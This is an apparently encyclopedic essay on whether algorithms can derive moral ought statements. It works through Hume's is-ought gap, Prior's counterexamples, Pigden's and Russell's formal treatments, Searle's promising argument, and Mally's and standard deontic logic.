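# Computing ought statements: whether an algorithm can produce ethical conclusions, and whether saying how it should is itself an ethical claim

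## What it means to compute an ought statement

An ought statement is a statement about what someone should do or what should be the case, such as "you should keep your promise" or "no child should go hungry". Computing an ought statement means reaching it by an algorithm, a finite set of exact instructions that a person or machine can follow step by step without judgement. The subject draws on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are, and on mathematical logic, which since the 1930s has had a precise account of what algorithms can and cannot do.

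The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* illustrates the difference between an ought and a plain fact with someone considering a third Dr Pepper. It is a fact that they have already had two. The claim that they shouldn't have another is different because it bears on what to do next. There are also several kinds of ought. A chess player has a reason to castle early, and a visitor to Rome has a reason of etiquette to do as the Romans do. Chess programs can compute what a player ought to do, in the chess sense, because the rules of chess define what counts as winning. Morality has no agreed rulebook of that kind. From here on, "ought" means the moral ought unless the sentence names another.

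Suppose Nigel has made a promise. "Nigel has a moral obligation to keep it" is a first-order ethical claim, a claim about what is right, wrong, good or obligatory. "The claim about Nigel reports a fact, just as 'Nyx is a black cat' does" is a metaethical claim, a claim about what sort of thing the first-order claim is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses Nigel and Nyx to introduce moral realism, the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can agree at one level and disagree at the other. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about every hard case and still both be realists.

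Some metaethical claims have first-order consequences, though. Schroeder (2015), in *Normative Ethics and Metaethics*, considers a philosopher who holds that the word "wrong" applies to all and only the actions that fail to maximise happiness. This appears to be a claim about a word, but anyone who accepts it can infer that an action is wrong if and only if it fails to maximise happiness, which is clearly a first-order claim. Other metaethical views have no such consequence. Schroeder's example is traditional noncognitivism, on which moral words serve to praise or condemn. The fact that people use "wrong" to condemn does not imply anything about which actions are wrong.

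An algorithm, in the sense used here, is what logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions. It yields the result in a finite number of steps if followed without mistakes. A human being could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and doing so takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The truth-table test is a standard example. To find out whether "p or not p" is always true, a person writes one row in which p is true and one in which p is false, then checks that the whole formula comes out true in both. A formula with thirty variables needs over a billion rows, but the test is still an effective method because, as Mundici and Sieg note in *Computability theory* (1998), the theory puts no limit on time or space.

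A yes-or-no question with many instances is decidable when one algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Key Computability Concepts* likewise calls a set decidable if it has a decision procedure, which outputs 1 for each member and 0 for each nonmember. The question "is this formula of propositional logic always true?" is decidable using truth tables. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers the same question for the richer logic that can express "all", "some" and relations between things.

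Saying that ought statements are computable is a weaker claim than it seems. Suppose each case in a list of a thousand moral cases has a correct yes-or-no answer. The list is then trivially decidable, because one of the possible tables of a thousand answers is correct and a program could simply read it out, even if nobody knows which table that is.

### Two options and two programs

In most proposals for computing ethics, a person or machine runs a procedure that takes facts and a standard as inputs and applies the standard to the facts to produce a verdict. The standard may be a rule, a value function or a set of moral premises.

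Someone must choose between two options that affect only Ann and Ben. Option A gives Ann a benefit of 10 and Ben a benefit of 1. Option B gives each of them 5. One program adds the benefits and picks the option with the larger total. Another gives priority to the worse-off person, here by picking the option with the higher minimum benefit.

| | Ann | Ben | Total | Smaller benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
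| Option A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Option B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The adding program returns "the chooser ought to take A", by 11 to 10. The worse-off program returns "the chooser ought to take B", by 5 to 1. A child could run either program with a pencil, and both meet all four conditions for an effective method. They start from the same facts but apply different standards, and nothing in either program settles which one to run.

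A compromise between the two does not avoid this. Let the score of an option be its total plus *k* times its smaller benefit. Option A then scores 11 + *k* and option B scores 10 + 5*k*, so B wins when *k* is greater than 1/4. Setting *k* to zero gives the adding program again, while a very large *k* makes the score depend almost entirely on the smaller benefit. Somebody has to choose *k*, because the arithmetic works equally well at 0.2, where A wins, and at 0.3, where B wins.

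The facts in the table also depend on how Ann's and Ben's benefits are compared. Adding 10 and 1 makes sense only if a unit of Ann's benefit is worth the same as a unit of Ben's. Suppose that Ben's figures were in units ten times too large. On the corrected scale, option A gives 10 and 10, and option B gives 5 and 50. The totals are now 20 and 55, so the adding program switches to B. The smaller benefits are 10 and 5, so the worse-off program switches to A. Both results change even though the programs' standards and what happens to Ann and Ben stay the same. Someone has to put the two people's benefits on a common scale before either program can start, and it is doubtful that measurement alone could determine that scale.

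### Leibniz and Bentham

The hope of settling moral questions by calculation is much older than the computer. Around 1300, the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull imagined a mechanical technique for answering questions about God, the soul and the nature of goodness. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who built a calculating machine and demonstrated it in 1673, took up the idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a method that would work as well for metaphysics, physics and ethics as it did for mathematics.

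In *The True Method*, a short French text probably written in 1677, Leibniz asked why mathematicians had escaped the errors that plagued everyone else. He answered that they can test a result easily, and that they perform the test on symbols rather than on the things themselves. For example, one can test the claim that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105 by casting out nines. Adding up the digits of each number until a single digit remains gives 3, 5 and 6. Multiplying 3 by 5 gives 15, whose digits also add up to 6. A mismatch would have revealed an error. Leibniz argued that if people had symbols that expressed all their thoughts as exactly as numerals express numbers, they could test an argument in morality or law in the same way, and could invite anyone who doubted a conclusion to sit down and calculate.

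Leibniz always added that the method would establish only what reasoning can establish from the information given, and that experience would have to supply some of that information. The language also needed definitions. Couturat (2012), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, a translation of a 1901 French study, describes the encyclopedia that Leibniz planned alongside the language, which was to begin by defining all the simple terms from which people build their thoughts.

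Leibniz expected moral philosophy to depend on metaphysics, which for him included knowledge of God and the soul, so he did not treat the moral standard as a separate input. He also thought metaphysics could be made as secure as geometry. Anyone who accepts both claims may hope to calculate the standard along with everything else. Otherwise, two people who disagree about the case of Ann and Ben can check each other's calculations, find no errors, and still disagree.

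A century later the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham wrote out actual instructions in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789. For a single person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness. Judging an act adds two more factors: fecundity, the chance that the sensation it produces will lead to more of the same kind, and purity, the chance that it will not lead to the opposite kind. The seventh factor is extent, the number of people affected.

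To judge an act, we start with one person whose interests it affects. We assign a value to each pleasure and pain the act produces, both initial and later, and subtract the total for pains from the total for pleasures. We repeat this for everyone concerned, add up the good balances and the bad balances separately, and compare the two totals. The result is the act's general tendency for the community.

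If the figures for Ann and Ben are balances of this kind, Bentham's last step is the adding program, and it picks A. He sets out his standard in the book's opening chapter, *The Principle of Utility*, where he claims that pain and pleasure alone point out what we ought to do. The calculus applies that claim but gives it no support against someone who thinks that Ben's position matters more than the total.

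The instructions are also not quite an algorithm as they stand. The fourth chapter gives no unit for intensity and no rule for combining intensity with duration, so a person following it must use judgement to measure intensity and weigh it against duration, which an effective method does not allow. Bentham partly concedes this. He observes that people who put a price on land consider how long and how surely they will hold it, but leave out the intensity of the pleasures it may bring, because nobody can estimate that before knowing how the owner will use the land. He offered the process as something to keep in view, without expecting anyone to complete it before every moral judgement or law, and thought that actual deliberation would be more exact the closer it came to this process.

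### Four things that "computing ethics" may mean

People who say a program computes ethics may mean any of four things, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

The most modest way to compute an ought statement is to derive it from moral premises that someone has supplied. Both programs for Ann and Ben do this perfectly. The task is modest only by comparison, because richer premises can make the derivation hard, and a long derivation may surprise even the people who wrote the premises.

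A much bolder aim is to derive moral verdicts from facts alone. According to Hume's law, this is impossible because no ought statement follows logically from purely factual premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* gives the example of someone who concludes from the fact that a person is in pain that something bad is happening. That conclusion presupposes that pain is bad. Philosophers call a premise that links facts to an ought a bridge premise.

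A program can also predict people's ethical judgments. Suppose that 70% of people, on hearing about Ann and Ben, would say that the chooser ought to take B. A program that had learned this from a survey could forecast the next person's answer fairly well. Its forecast would be about respondents, and would remain correct even if the majority were wrong about what the chooser ought to do. Concluding from the forecast that the chooser ought to take B requires a bridge premise, such as that one ought to do what most people would judge right, and many people reject that premise.

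The last achievement is to establish that a standard is correct. Neither program does this, and there is no consensus on which standard is correct. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, which favours building machines that make ethical decisions, concedes that no theory of right action based on a single principle is generally accepted. LessWrong's *Metaethics* describes a similar complaint by the writer Luke Muehlhauser, that what he calls austere metaethics can identify the right action only once someone has assumed a definition of "right".

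The survey suggests that the adding program would predict people's judgements poorly, even though it derives its verdict from its premise without error. The worse-off program would predict them rather well. Whether that supports its standard depends on whether people's judgements are evidence about what is right, which also needs a philosophical argument.

### Procedure claims

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable decision procedure strong enough, at least in some cases, to settle which of several competing interests should come first, and whether rational inquiry could establish that the procedure exists and is reasonable. He used "decision procedure" more loosely than logicians do, since his question doesn't require that a machine could run it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*,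 he had turned away from the fashionable project of analysing what moral words mean and wanted to describe a general method of moral decision making instead, a change that makes much depend on what counts as "reasonable".

A procedure claim is a claim that people should reach ethical conclusions by a stated procedure. One example is "Moral conclusions should come from adding up benefits", which sounds like advice about method, like "accountants should check every sum twice". On LessWrong, the general question "How would we compute goodness?" is classed as metaethics, as opposed to questions about which particular policies are good. Yet anyone who accepts the procedure claim about adding and the figures for Ann and Ben seems bound to reach the first-order conclusion that the chooser ought to take A. How much of that conclusion was already in the procedure claim depends on how one reads the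 "should".

The first question is which ought statements an algorithm can produce, from what inputs, and where logic, the limits of computation or the nature of moral judgement limit what it can produce. The second is whether "ethics should be computed like this" is itself an ethical claim, and what happens when someone who relies on a procedure has to defend the standard built into it.

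## Whether an ought can be derived from facts alone

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained that other writers on morality began by proving that God exists, or by making observations about human affairs, in sentences joined by "is" and "is not". Then they switched, without notice, to sentences that all contained "ought" or "ought not". Hume wanted them to explain the change, since it seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce an ought from statements of such a different kind.

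In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Pigden (1989) gives the example of someone who argues from "God commands that I do X" to "I ought to do X". The conclusion does not follow until we add the bridge premise "If God commands that I do X, then I ought to do X", which itself looks like a moral principle.

Hume's law says that no deduction of an ought from facts alone is valid, though Hume himself only asked for an explanation. An argument is valid when its form guarantees a true conclusion if all the premises are true. Pigden thinks that Hume did hold a view of this kind and probably had syllogisms in mind, such as "all whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air". The conclusion of a valid syllogism never contains a term missing from the premises, so no valid syllogism leads from ought-free premises to an ought. But modern logic includes many other valid arguments,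 and some introduce new terms.

### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's law in a book of 1949. Eleven years later Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, rejected it, using examples of which the best known is about tea:

- Tea-drinking is common in England. Therefore, tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because "P or Q" is true whenever P is true. Now take the disjunction as a premise and add the denial of its first half:

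- Tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Tea-drinking is not common in England. Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is also valid, because if at least one of two statements is true and the one about tea is false, the one about New Zealanders must be true.

Hume's law fails whether or not the disjunction is an ethical statement. If it is, a factual statement about tea entails an ethical one. If it isn't, the argument about shooting New Zealanders has an ethical conclusion but no ethical premise, since the denial that tea-drinking is common is plainly factual. Whether the English really drink tea doesn't matter, because Hume's law is about which arguments are valid, and a valid argument may have false premises.

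One way out is to put the disjunction in a third class of mixed statements, neither ethical nor factual. Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility*, objects that Hume's law is supposed to rule out deducing an ethical conclusion from any non-ethical premises, and mixed statements would be non-ethical. Another way out is to reject the rule that Q follows from "P or Q" and "not P", as some logicians do for independent reasons.

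Humberstone describes a version of the dilemma that does not use that rule. Let E be an ethical statement and F a factual one. The argument assumes that the negation of a non-ethical statement is always non-ethical. "E or F" follows from F, so a defender of Hume's law has to call it non-ethical. Its negation, "neither E nor F", is then also non-ethical. But "neither E nor F" entails "not E", so "not E" must be non-ethical, and so must its negation, "not not E". But "not not E" entails E, so a non-ethical statement entails an ethical one, contrary to Hume's law.

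Even so, Prior's argument doesn't let anyone conclude from English tea-drinking that New Zealanders ought to be shot. Someone who accepts the disjunction only because tea-drinking is common would have to deny that it is common to reach that conclusion. Several philosophers have tried to explain exactly what is wrong with Prior's examples and to restate Hume's law so that they don't refute it.

### Oughts and hedgehogs

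Pigden argues that the ought in Prior's conclusion is vacuous. "Tea-drinking is common in England" also entails "tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", but nobody would think we had learned something about hedgehogs from facts about tea. In Pigden's sense, an expression is vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument remains valid. "Ought to be shot" is vacuous in the conclusion about tea because the argument remains valid if we replace it with "are hedgehogs", "ought not to be shot" or "play the cello".

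In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden reports a proof that any non-logical expression that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises is vacuous in that conclusion. Hume's law then becomes the thesis that no non-vacuous ought follows from ought-free premises. The argument for shooting all New Zealanders is no exception, because its disjunctive premise already contains the words "ought to be shot".

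In a harder example from Prior, "undertakers are church officers" entails that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Prior did not count the oughts here as vacuous, since replacing only one of them makes the argument invalid. Pigden replies that the fair test is to replace both at once, which leaves the argument valid. The same premise entails, for example, that if church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs.

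The proof assumes that "ought" is not a logical word like "and" or "all", whose meaning stays fixed when we test an argument for validity. Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, treats it as one. In a typical deontic logic, "if it is obligatory to pay, it is permitted to pay" follows from any premise, but the inference becomes invalid if we replace "permitted" with "forbidden". Pigden answers that deontic logic isn't logic proper. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, finds this too restrictive because people who argue about Hume's law have a wider notion of consequence in mind. For example, nobody denies that "it is possible that it is raining" follows from "it is raining", although the logic of "and", "not" and "all" does not cover that step.

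Gerhard Schurz proved a version of Hume's law that allows for deontic logic. As Pigden explains it, the result applies to any deontic logic that we can set up without axioms in which the same letter appears both inside and outside the scope of "it ought to be that", such as "If A ought to be the case, then A is possible". In such a logic, if an ought appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace any predicate inside the scope of the ought with any other and the argument stays valid. For example, if some factual premises entail a conclusion that includes "we ought to smite the godless", they also entail a parallel conclusion with "we ought to smite the godly" in its place, and another with "we ought not to smite the godless", so the ought does not tell anyone what to do.

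Neither result depends on anything special about morality. Pigden's also holds for the word "hedgehog", and Schurz's holds for "Mary believes that" as well as for "it ought to be that". Pigden once thought that Schurz's proof supported noncognitivism, but changed his mind for this reason.

### Karmo's arguments that are valid but never sound

In 1988 Toomas Karmo proposed that whether a sentence is ethical can depend on the facts. Maitzen (1998) quotes his definitions in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* to attack them. Karmo defines an ethical standard as an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that all sides agree is ethical, and he holds that one such standard is correct. For him, a sentence is ethical in a given possible world if it is true in that world according to one standard and false according to another.

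In a world where tea-drinking is common in England, Prior's disjunction is true on every standard, so it isn't ethical there, and inferring it from the fact about tea yields only another non-ethical sentence. In a world where tea-drinking isn't common in England, the disjunction is true on standards that condemn New Zealanders and false on those that don't. It is therefore ethical in that world, so the argument that uses it to condemn New Zealanders has an ethical premise.

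Karmo then argues that no sound argument, meaning a valid one whose premises are all true, has only non-ethical premises and an ethical conclusion. Suppose a sound argument has an ethical conclusion. Its premises and conclusion are all true on the correct standard. Since the conclusion is ethical, it is false on some other standard. The argument is valid, so at least one premise must also be false on that other standard. That premise is ethical, because it is true on one standard and false on another in the same world.

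This relies on ethical sentences being true or false, and it does not apply to valid arguments with false premises. It also means that nobody can tell whether a sentence is ethical just by reading it. Karmo's example is "Everything that Alfie says is true". Together with "Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere", it entails that everyone ought to be sincere. The sentence about Alfie is not ethical if he talks only about the weather, but it is if he has ever said what anyone ought to do. In that case, a person who accepts it takes on a moral commitment, perhaps without knowing it.

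Maitzen's counterexample has two premises. The first is that some ethical sentences are true. The second is that either no ethical sentence is true or torturing babies for fun is wrong. Together they imply that torturing babies for fun is wrong. Maitzen argues that the second premise isn't always ethical, as Karmo's definition implies. If moral nihilism were correct, no ethical sentence would be true. The second premise would then be true because its first half would be true, so it could not be an ethical sentence.

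This does seem to be a problem for Karmo's definition, but it is less clear that we get a sound argument from facts to an ought. In a world where nihilism is correct, the premise that some ethical sentences are true is false, so the argument is unsound. In a world where nihilism is false, the truth of the disjunction depends entirely on whether torturing babies for fun is wrong, so the disjunction is hardly a factual premise.

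### Russell's barrier theorems

Russell points out that Hume's law resembles several theses that few philosophers dispute. Premises about particular things do not entail a conclusion about all things, and premises about the past and present do not entail a conclusion about the future. Her explanation for all of them is that some change can make the conclusion false without affecting the premises. For example, adding a black swan makes "all swans are white" false but leaves "this swan is white" true.

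In Russell's treatment of Hume's law, a model is a set of possible worlds. One is the actual world, and at least one is what Russell calls superb, meaning that everyone in it does what they ought to do. "It ought to be that p" is true when p is true in every superb world. Russell defines a sentence as normative if it can go from true to false when we change only which worlds count as superb, keeping the worlds and everything that happens in them the same.

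A chooser must take option A or option B, each of which benefits Ann and Ben. In one world the chooser takes A, and in another the chooser takes B. The sentence "the chooser ought to take B" is true if only the B-world is superb and false if only the A-world is, even though the benefits each option gives Ann and Ben haven't changed. The sentence is therefore normative, unlike "option A has the larger total."

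Russell's theorem is that non-normative premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model of the premises, the conclusion stays true however we change the superb worlds. To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true, and changing its superb worlds gives a new model in which the conclusion is false. The premises are still true in the new model because they aren't normative, so the argument is invalid.

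The disjunction about tea is normative by this test, because it can change from true to false in a model where tea-drinking isn't common. But tea-drinking is common in every model of Prior's factual premise, so changing the superb worlds in those models can't make the disjunction false. Prior's step from the fact to the disjunction is therefore valid and falls under the exception. The premises of the argument for shooting New Zealanders are normative when taken together, so that argument doesn't derive an ought from facts alone.

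The exception covers every valid argument from factual premises. Changing which worlds are superb leaves the factual premises true, so if the argument is valid, its conclusion stays true too. The theorem by itself therefore can't help anyone pick out the valid arguments. It is useful because it describes what they have in common, which is that, given the facts in the premises, their conclusions are true whichever worlds are superb. Facts therefore entail only those ought statements that, given those facts, are true under every standard in the models.

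Some of these statements are more interesting than Prior's disjunction. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that, if they are right, "Nigel cannot keep his promise" entails "it is not the case that Nigel ought to keep his promise". This is valid in Russell's models because the superb worlds are always chosen from the possible ones, and Nigel keeps his promise in none of them. Vranas raised a similar case in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* (2010), against an earlier version of the theorem that had no exception clause. "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", since what is true in all worlds is true in the superb ones. Vranas concluded that Hume's law without exceptions is false. Someone who regards "ought implies can" as a moral principle may answer that Russell has built a bridge premise into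 her logic.

The models also make a larger assumption, that any non-empty set of possible worlds may count as superb, whatever the facts are. This is reasonable for a theory of logical consequence, which should be neutral about what is right. But the theorem then can't show that moral facts are independent of other facts, because that independence is built into the models. Guevara (2008), in *Rebutting formally valid counterexamples to the Humean "is-ought" dictum*, doubts more generally that either the formal counterexamples or the formal barriers can settle the question as decisively as they appear to. He prefers an informal argument against the counterexamples.

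### Searle's promise

In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, Searle (1964) tried to derive an ought that is neither idle nor negative. He starts from the fact that Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars", and reaches "Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars" in four steps, stating what each requires.

| Move | What Searle adds | How he classes it |
|---|---|---|
| From Jones's words to "Jones promised" | In conditions C, anyone who says these words promises; conditions C hold | A fact about English, and an empirical fact |
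| To "Jones placed himself under an obligation" | Every promise is an act of placing oneself under an obligation | True by definition |
| To "Jones is under an obligation" | Those who place themselves under an obligation are under one, other things being equal; other things are equal | True by definition, and a condition that need not involve evaluation |
| To "Jones ought to pay" | One ought to do what one is under an obligation to do, other things being equal; other things are equal | The same |

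Conditions C include that Smith is present, that both men are conscious and speak English, and that Jones isn't acting in a play, joking or under hypnosis. Searle argues that all these conditions are empirical, even if the list has no sharp boundary.

James and Judith Thomson attacked the phrase "other things are equal" in Searle's argument. The phrase means that no other consideration outweighs the promise, which sounds like a moral judgement. In Pigden's example of such a consideration, the promiser has a needy relative whom the same money would save from death or destitution. Searle replies that the condition is met as long as nobody in fact has a reason to offer against keeping the promise. If that fails, he is willing to move the phrase into the conclusion and derive "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden agrees that this would still be a real moral conclusion, so the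 Thomsons' objection does not defeat the argument.

Richard Hare's objection, which Pigden develops, is more damaging. Searle's argument requires that promising creates an obligation by definition, so that anyone who denied this would be misunderstanding the word "promise". But William Godwin denied it in 1793, and he understood the word. He thought that a promise makes no difference to what we ought to do, because we ought to do what is just because it is just, and ought not to do what is unjust even if we have promised to.

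Pigden compares promising to duelling. The Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of plotting to bring Catholicism into Britain and would not apologise, so Wellington challenged him to a duel. By the rules of duelling, Winchelsea then ought to apologise or fight. We can understand these rules and apply them correctly while thinking that duelling is barbaric and that Winchelsea had no moral duty to turn up. In the same way, the facts about Jones and the meaning of "promise" entail only that Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising. To reach the moral ought, we must add a bridge premise such as "if the rules of promising require a person to do something, then morally they ought to do it", which Godwin would have rejected.

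Searle has two answers. First, he distinguishes questions inside an institution from questions about it. Inside the institution, "ought one to keep one's promises?" is as empty as "are triangles three-sided?", and whether to have the institution at all is a separate question. This seems to concede Hare's point, since a person who wants to know what to do may be asking whether to have the institution. Searle's other answer is that obligations require consent by definition, and Winchelsea never consented to duel. Pigden replies with the example of Orestes, who in Greek tragedy is obliged both to avenge his father by killing his mother and to spare her because she is his mother. Orestes consented to neither obligation. People throughout history have believed they had obligations they never chose, and they were not misusing the word.

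The argument over Searle is about definitions. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" isn't valid by its form alone, but it becomes valid once we add "no bachelor has a wife", which is true by definition. Pigden separates the claim that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises by logic alone from the claim that none follows by logic and definitions together. Searle's argument threatens only the second claim, and so does Hume's own definition of virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator a pleasing sentiment of approval. With that definition, Hume could argue from facts about how people feel to the conclusion that keeping promises is a virtue. Pigden thinks the definition is false, because an informed and impartial spectator might approve of something that is not a virtue. G. E. Moore made famous the question of whether any such definition is true, which can't be answered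 by logic.

### What a program with only facts can output

Suppose that a program has a consistent list of facts about Ann, Ben and everything else, contains no bridge premise, and draws only valid inferences. It can still print sentences with "ought" in them. One is "Option A has the larger total, or the chooser ought to burn the building down", which is worthless. Another is "If the chooser ought to take whichever option has the larger total, then the chooser ought to take A." The oughts in this second sentence are vacuous in Pigden's sense, because the inference would still be valid if "will" replaced "ought to" in both places. But the sentence is useful to anyone who already accepts the standard in its first half. Working out what each standard implies, and leaving the choice of standard to somebody else, may be the best such a program can do.

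The program can also output ought statements that are relative to an institution's rules, such as "according to the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay". If its logic includes "ought implies can" and option A is no longer available, it can derive that it is not the case that the chooser ought to take A. But if both options are open and nothing in its facts or logic favours one standard over another, it cannot derive that the chooser ought to take A. A faster computer would not help, because the conclusion does not follow and so has no proof.

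The list of facts has to be consistent because in classical logic contradictory premises entail everything. If the program has stored both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open", it can derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Checking the premises for the word "ought" also won't keep out every moral assumption. "Everything the ethics committee says is true" does not contain the word, but it works like the premise about Alfie once the committee says what someone ought to do.

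Non-deductive reasoning might still support moral conclusions. After seeing many white swans, we can sensibly expect the next one to be white, even though our observations don't entail it. A program might similarly treat a moral standard as a hypothesis supported by evidence, or infer people's values from their behaviour. However, we can check a prediction about a swan by looking at the swan, while people disagree about what would count as checking an ought. Another possibility is to find a moral premise that nobody can reasonably refuse. Alan Gewirth tried to do this by asking what anyone who acts for a purpose must accept.

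Hume's law is also compatible with the view that moral facts are natural facts, as Pigden points out, though he rejects that view. "The glass contains H2O" does not entail "the glass contains water" by logic alone, and the words "H2O" and "water" differ in meaning, yet water is H2O. Being right might likewise be identical to a natural property, such as producing the most happiness. The program's list would then already include the fact that an action is right, described in other words. But to print "this action is right", the program would still need a premise identifying the two properties, and someone would have to find out that the premise was true.

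## Logics of obligation and what they can derive

Once someone has supplied moral premises, a program needs rules for reasoning with them. "Keep your promises" and "this is a promise of yours" together seem to imply "keep this promise". But a valid argument must lead from true premises to a true conclusion, and commands don't seem to be true or false. So commands apparently can't appear in valid arguments, yet some of them seem to follow from others. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed this out in 1937, and Alf Ross named it Jørgensen's dilemma in 1944 (Sievers 2016). Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, finds a consensus among philosophers that imperatives are neither true nor false, and traces it to Aristotle's distinction between assertions and requests.

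Moral realists can reply that "you ought to keep this promise" is a factual claim, not a command, so it can follow from other statements in the ordinary way. Noncognitivists can't give this reply as easily, and neither can anyone who wants to reason with laws or orders.

Another answer separates norms from statements about norms. A traffic officer may say "You may park here for one hour" to give permission, which creates a norm. A passer-by may use the same sentence to report what the town's rules allow, and that report is true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), some logicians therefore limit deontic logic to reports like the passer-by's. But a logic of reports doesn't explain how a set of rules generates requirements, so it leaves open whether rules that require each of two things also require both together.

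Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents a norm as a pair of a condition and a requirement, and the pair need not be true or false. Suppose Nigel's norms are (he promised, he pays) and (he is late, he apologises). If the only input is that he promised, the output is an obligation to pay and no obligation to apologise. Pigozzi and van der Torre present norm-based logics of this kind as a response to Jørgensen's dilemma. The drawback is that obligations exist only as outputs, so it is unclear how to handle "murder is wrong and people sometimes commit it", which joins an obligation to a fact.

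A program can transform sentences by rules whether or not the sentences are true, so the dilemma doesn't prevent it from running. But the dilemma removes the usual reason for trusting the rules, which is that they never lead from truths to a falsehood. Such rules can each look sensible and still give badly wrong results when combined, as the first published set did.

### Mally's system and its collapse

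The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926. In 1919 everybody had been talking about self-determination, and Mally wanted to get clear about what the word meant. He soon came to think that the real difficulty was the concept of ought, which he regarded as the basic concept of ethics and set out to capture in axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally’s Deontic Logic* lists five:

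| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| I | If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C | ((A → OB) and (B → C)) → (A → OC) |
| II | If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires both | ((A → OB) and (A → OC)) → (A → O(B and C)) |
| III | "A requires B" is equivalent to "the conditional 'if A, then B' ought to hold" | (A → OB) ↔ O(A → B) |
| IV | The unconditionally obligatory is obligatory | Ou |
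| V | The unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation | not (u → O not-u) |

OA means "A ought to be the case", and u stands for whatever is unconditionally obligatory. Mally wrote an exclamation mark where Lokhorst (1999) and most modern logicians write O. The arrow is material implication, so "A → B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case, even if A and B are unrelated.

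The axioms sound reasonable in words, but they imply that a state of affairs is obligatory if and only if it is actual. To prove that whatever is actual is obligatory, let A be "Nigel breaks his promise" and suppose that he does break it.

1. A is true, so u → A is true.
2. Ou is an axiom, so A → Ou is true.
3. Axiom I, with u in place of B and A in place of C, gives A → OA.
4. A is true, so OA is true. Nigel ought to break his promise.

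For the other half, let A be "Nigel keeps his promise". Suppose that OA is true but A is false.

1. OA is true, so u → OA is true.
2. A is false, so A → not-u is true.
3. Axiom I, with u in place of A, A in place of B and not-u in place of C, gives u → O not-u.
4. Axiom V denies exactly this, so OA can't be true when A is false.

Karl Menger published the result in 1939 that "obligatory" is equivalent to "true" in Mally's logic, and observed that we could therefore insert or delete the sign for "ought" anywhere. A program running this logic would derive an ought from every fact it was given. Its output would be useless as ethics, although it would breach Hume's law much more thoroughly than anything Prior proposed.

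Mally himself had noticed several strange consequences, including that the facts ought to be the case. He defended them by saying that he had discovered a concept of "correct willing", or willing in accordance with the facts, that was distinct from ordinary obligation. Menger answered that the equivalence of A and OA conflicts with some of Mally's own remarks about ought. For example, Nigel may have a duty to pay in cash or by cheque without having a duty to use either one in particular. Mally recognised this distinction, but the equivalence removes it.

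Both halves of the proof use Axiom I, and an everyday example gives another reason to distrust it. Suppose that if John has stolen something, he ought to go to jail, and that John is so ill that he will die if he goes to jail. By Axiom I, if John has stolen something, he ought to die. The axiom extends an obligation through any true conditional, including one that is true only because of John's health. We can replace it with a rule that applies only when "B → C" is a theorem of the logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, making that change and dropping Axiom III gives a system equivalent to today's standard deontic logic, provided we read u as a logical truth.

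Menger blamed the underlying logic of "if" instead. Lokhorst followed this up by basing the axioms on relevance logic, in which "u → A" doesn't follow merely from the truth of A. The collapse can then no longer be derived. Lokhorst later helped to design a program that uses the collapse as one of its tests for rejecting a logic.

### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic became an established subject after the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published a paper on it in 1951. Standard deontic logic, which developed from his system, adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic:

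- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
- Op → not O(not-p). Obligations never conflict.
- If p is a theorem, then Op is also a theorem.

Permission needs no principles of its own, because "p is permitted" is short for "not-p is not obligatory".

The usual models are like the ones in Russell's proof of Hume's law, except that the superb worlds are here called acceptable, and which worlds are acceptable can vary from world to world. Every world has at least one world acceptable from it, and Op is true in a world when p is true in every world acceptable from it. Obligations can't conflict in these models, because if Op and O(not-p) were both true in a world, p would be both true and false in some world acceptable from it.

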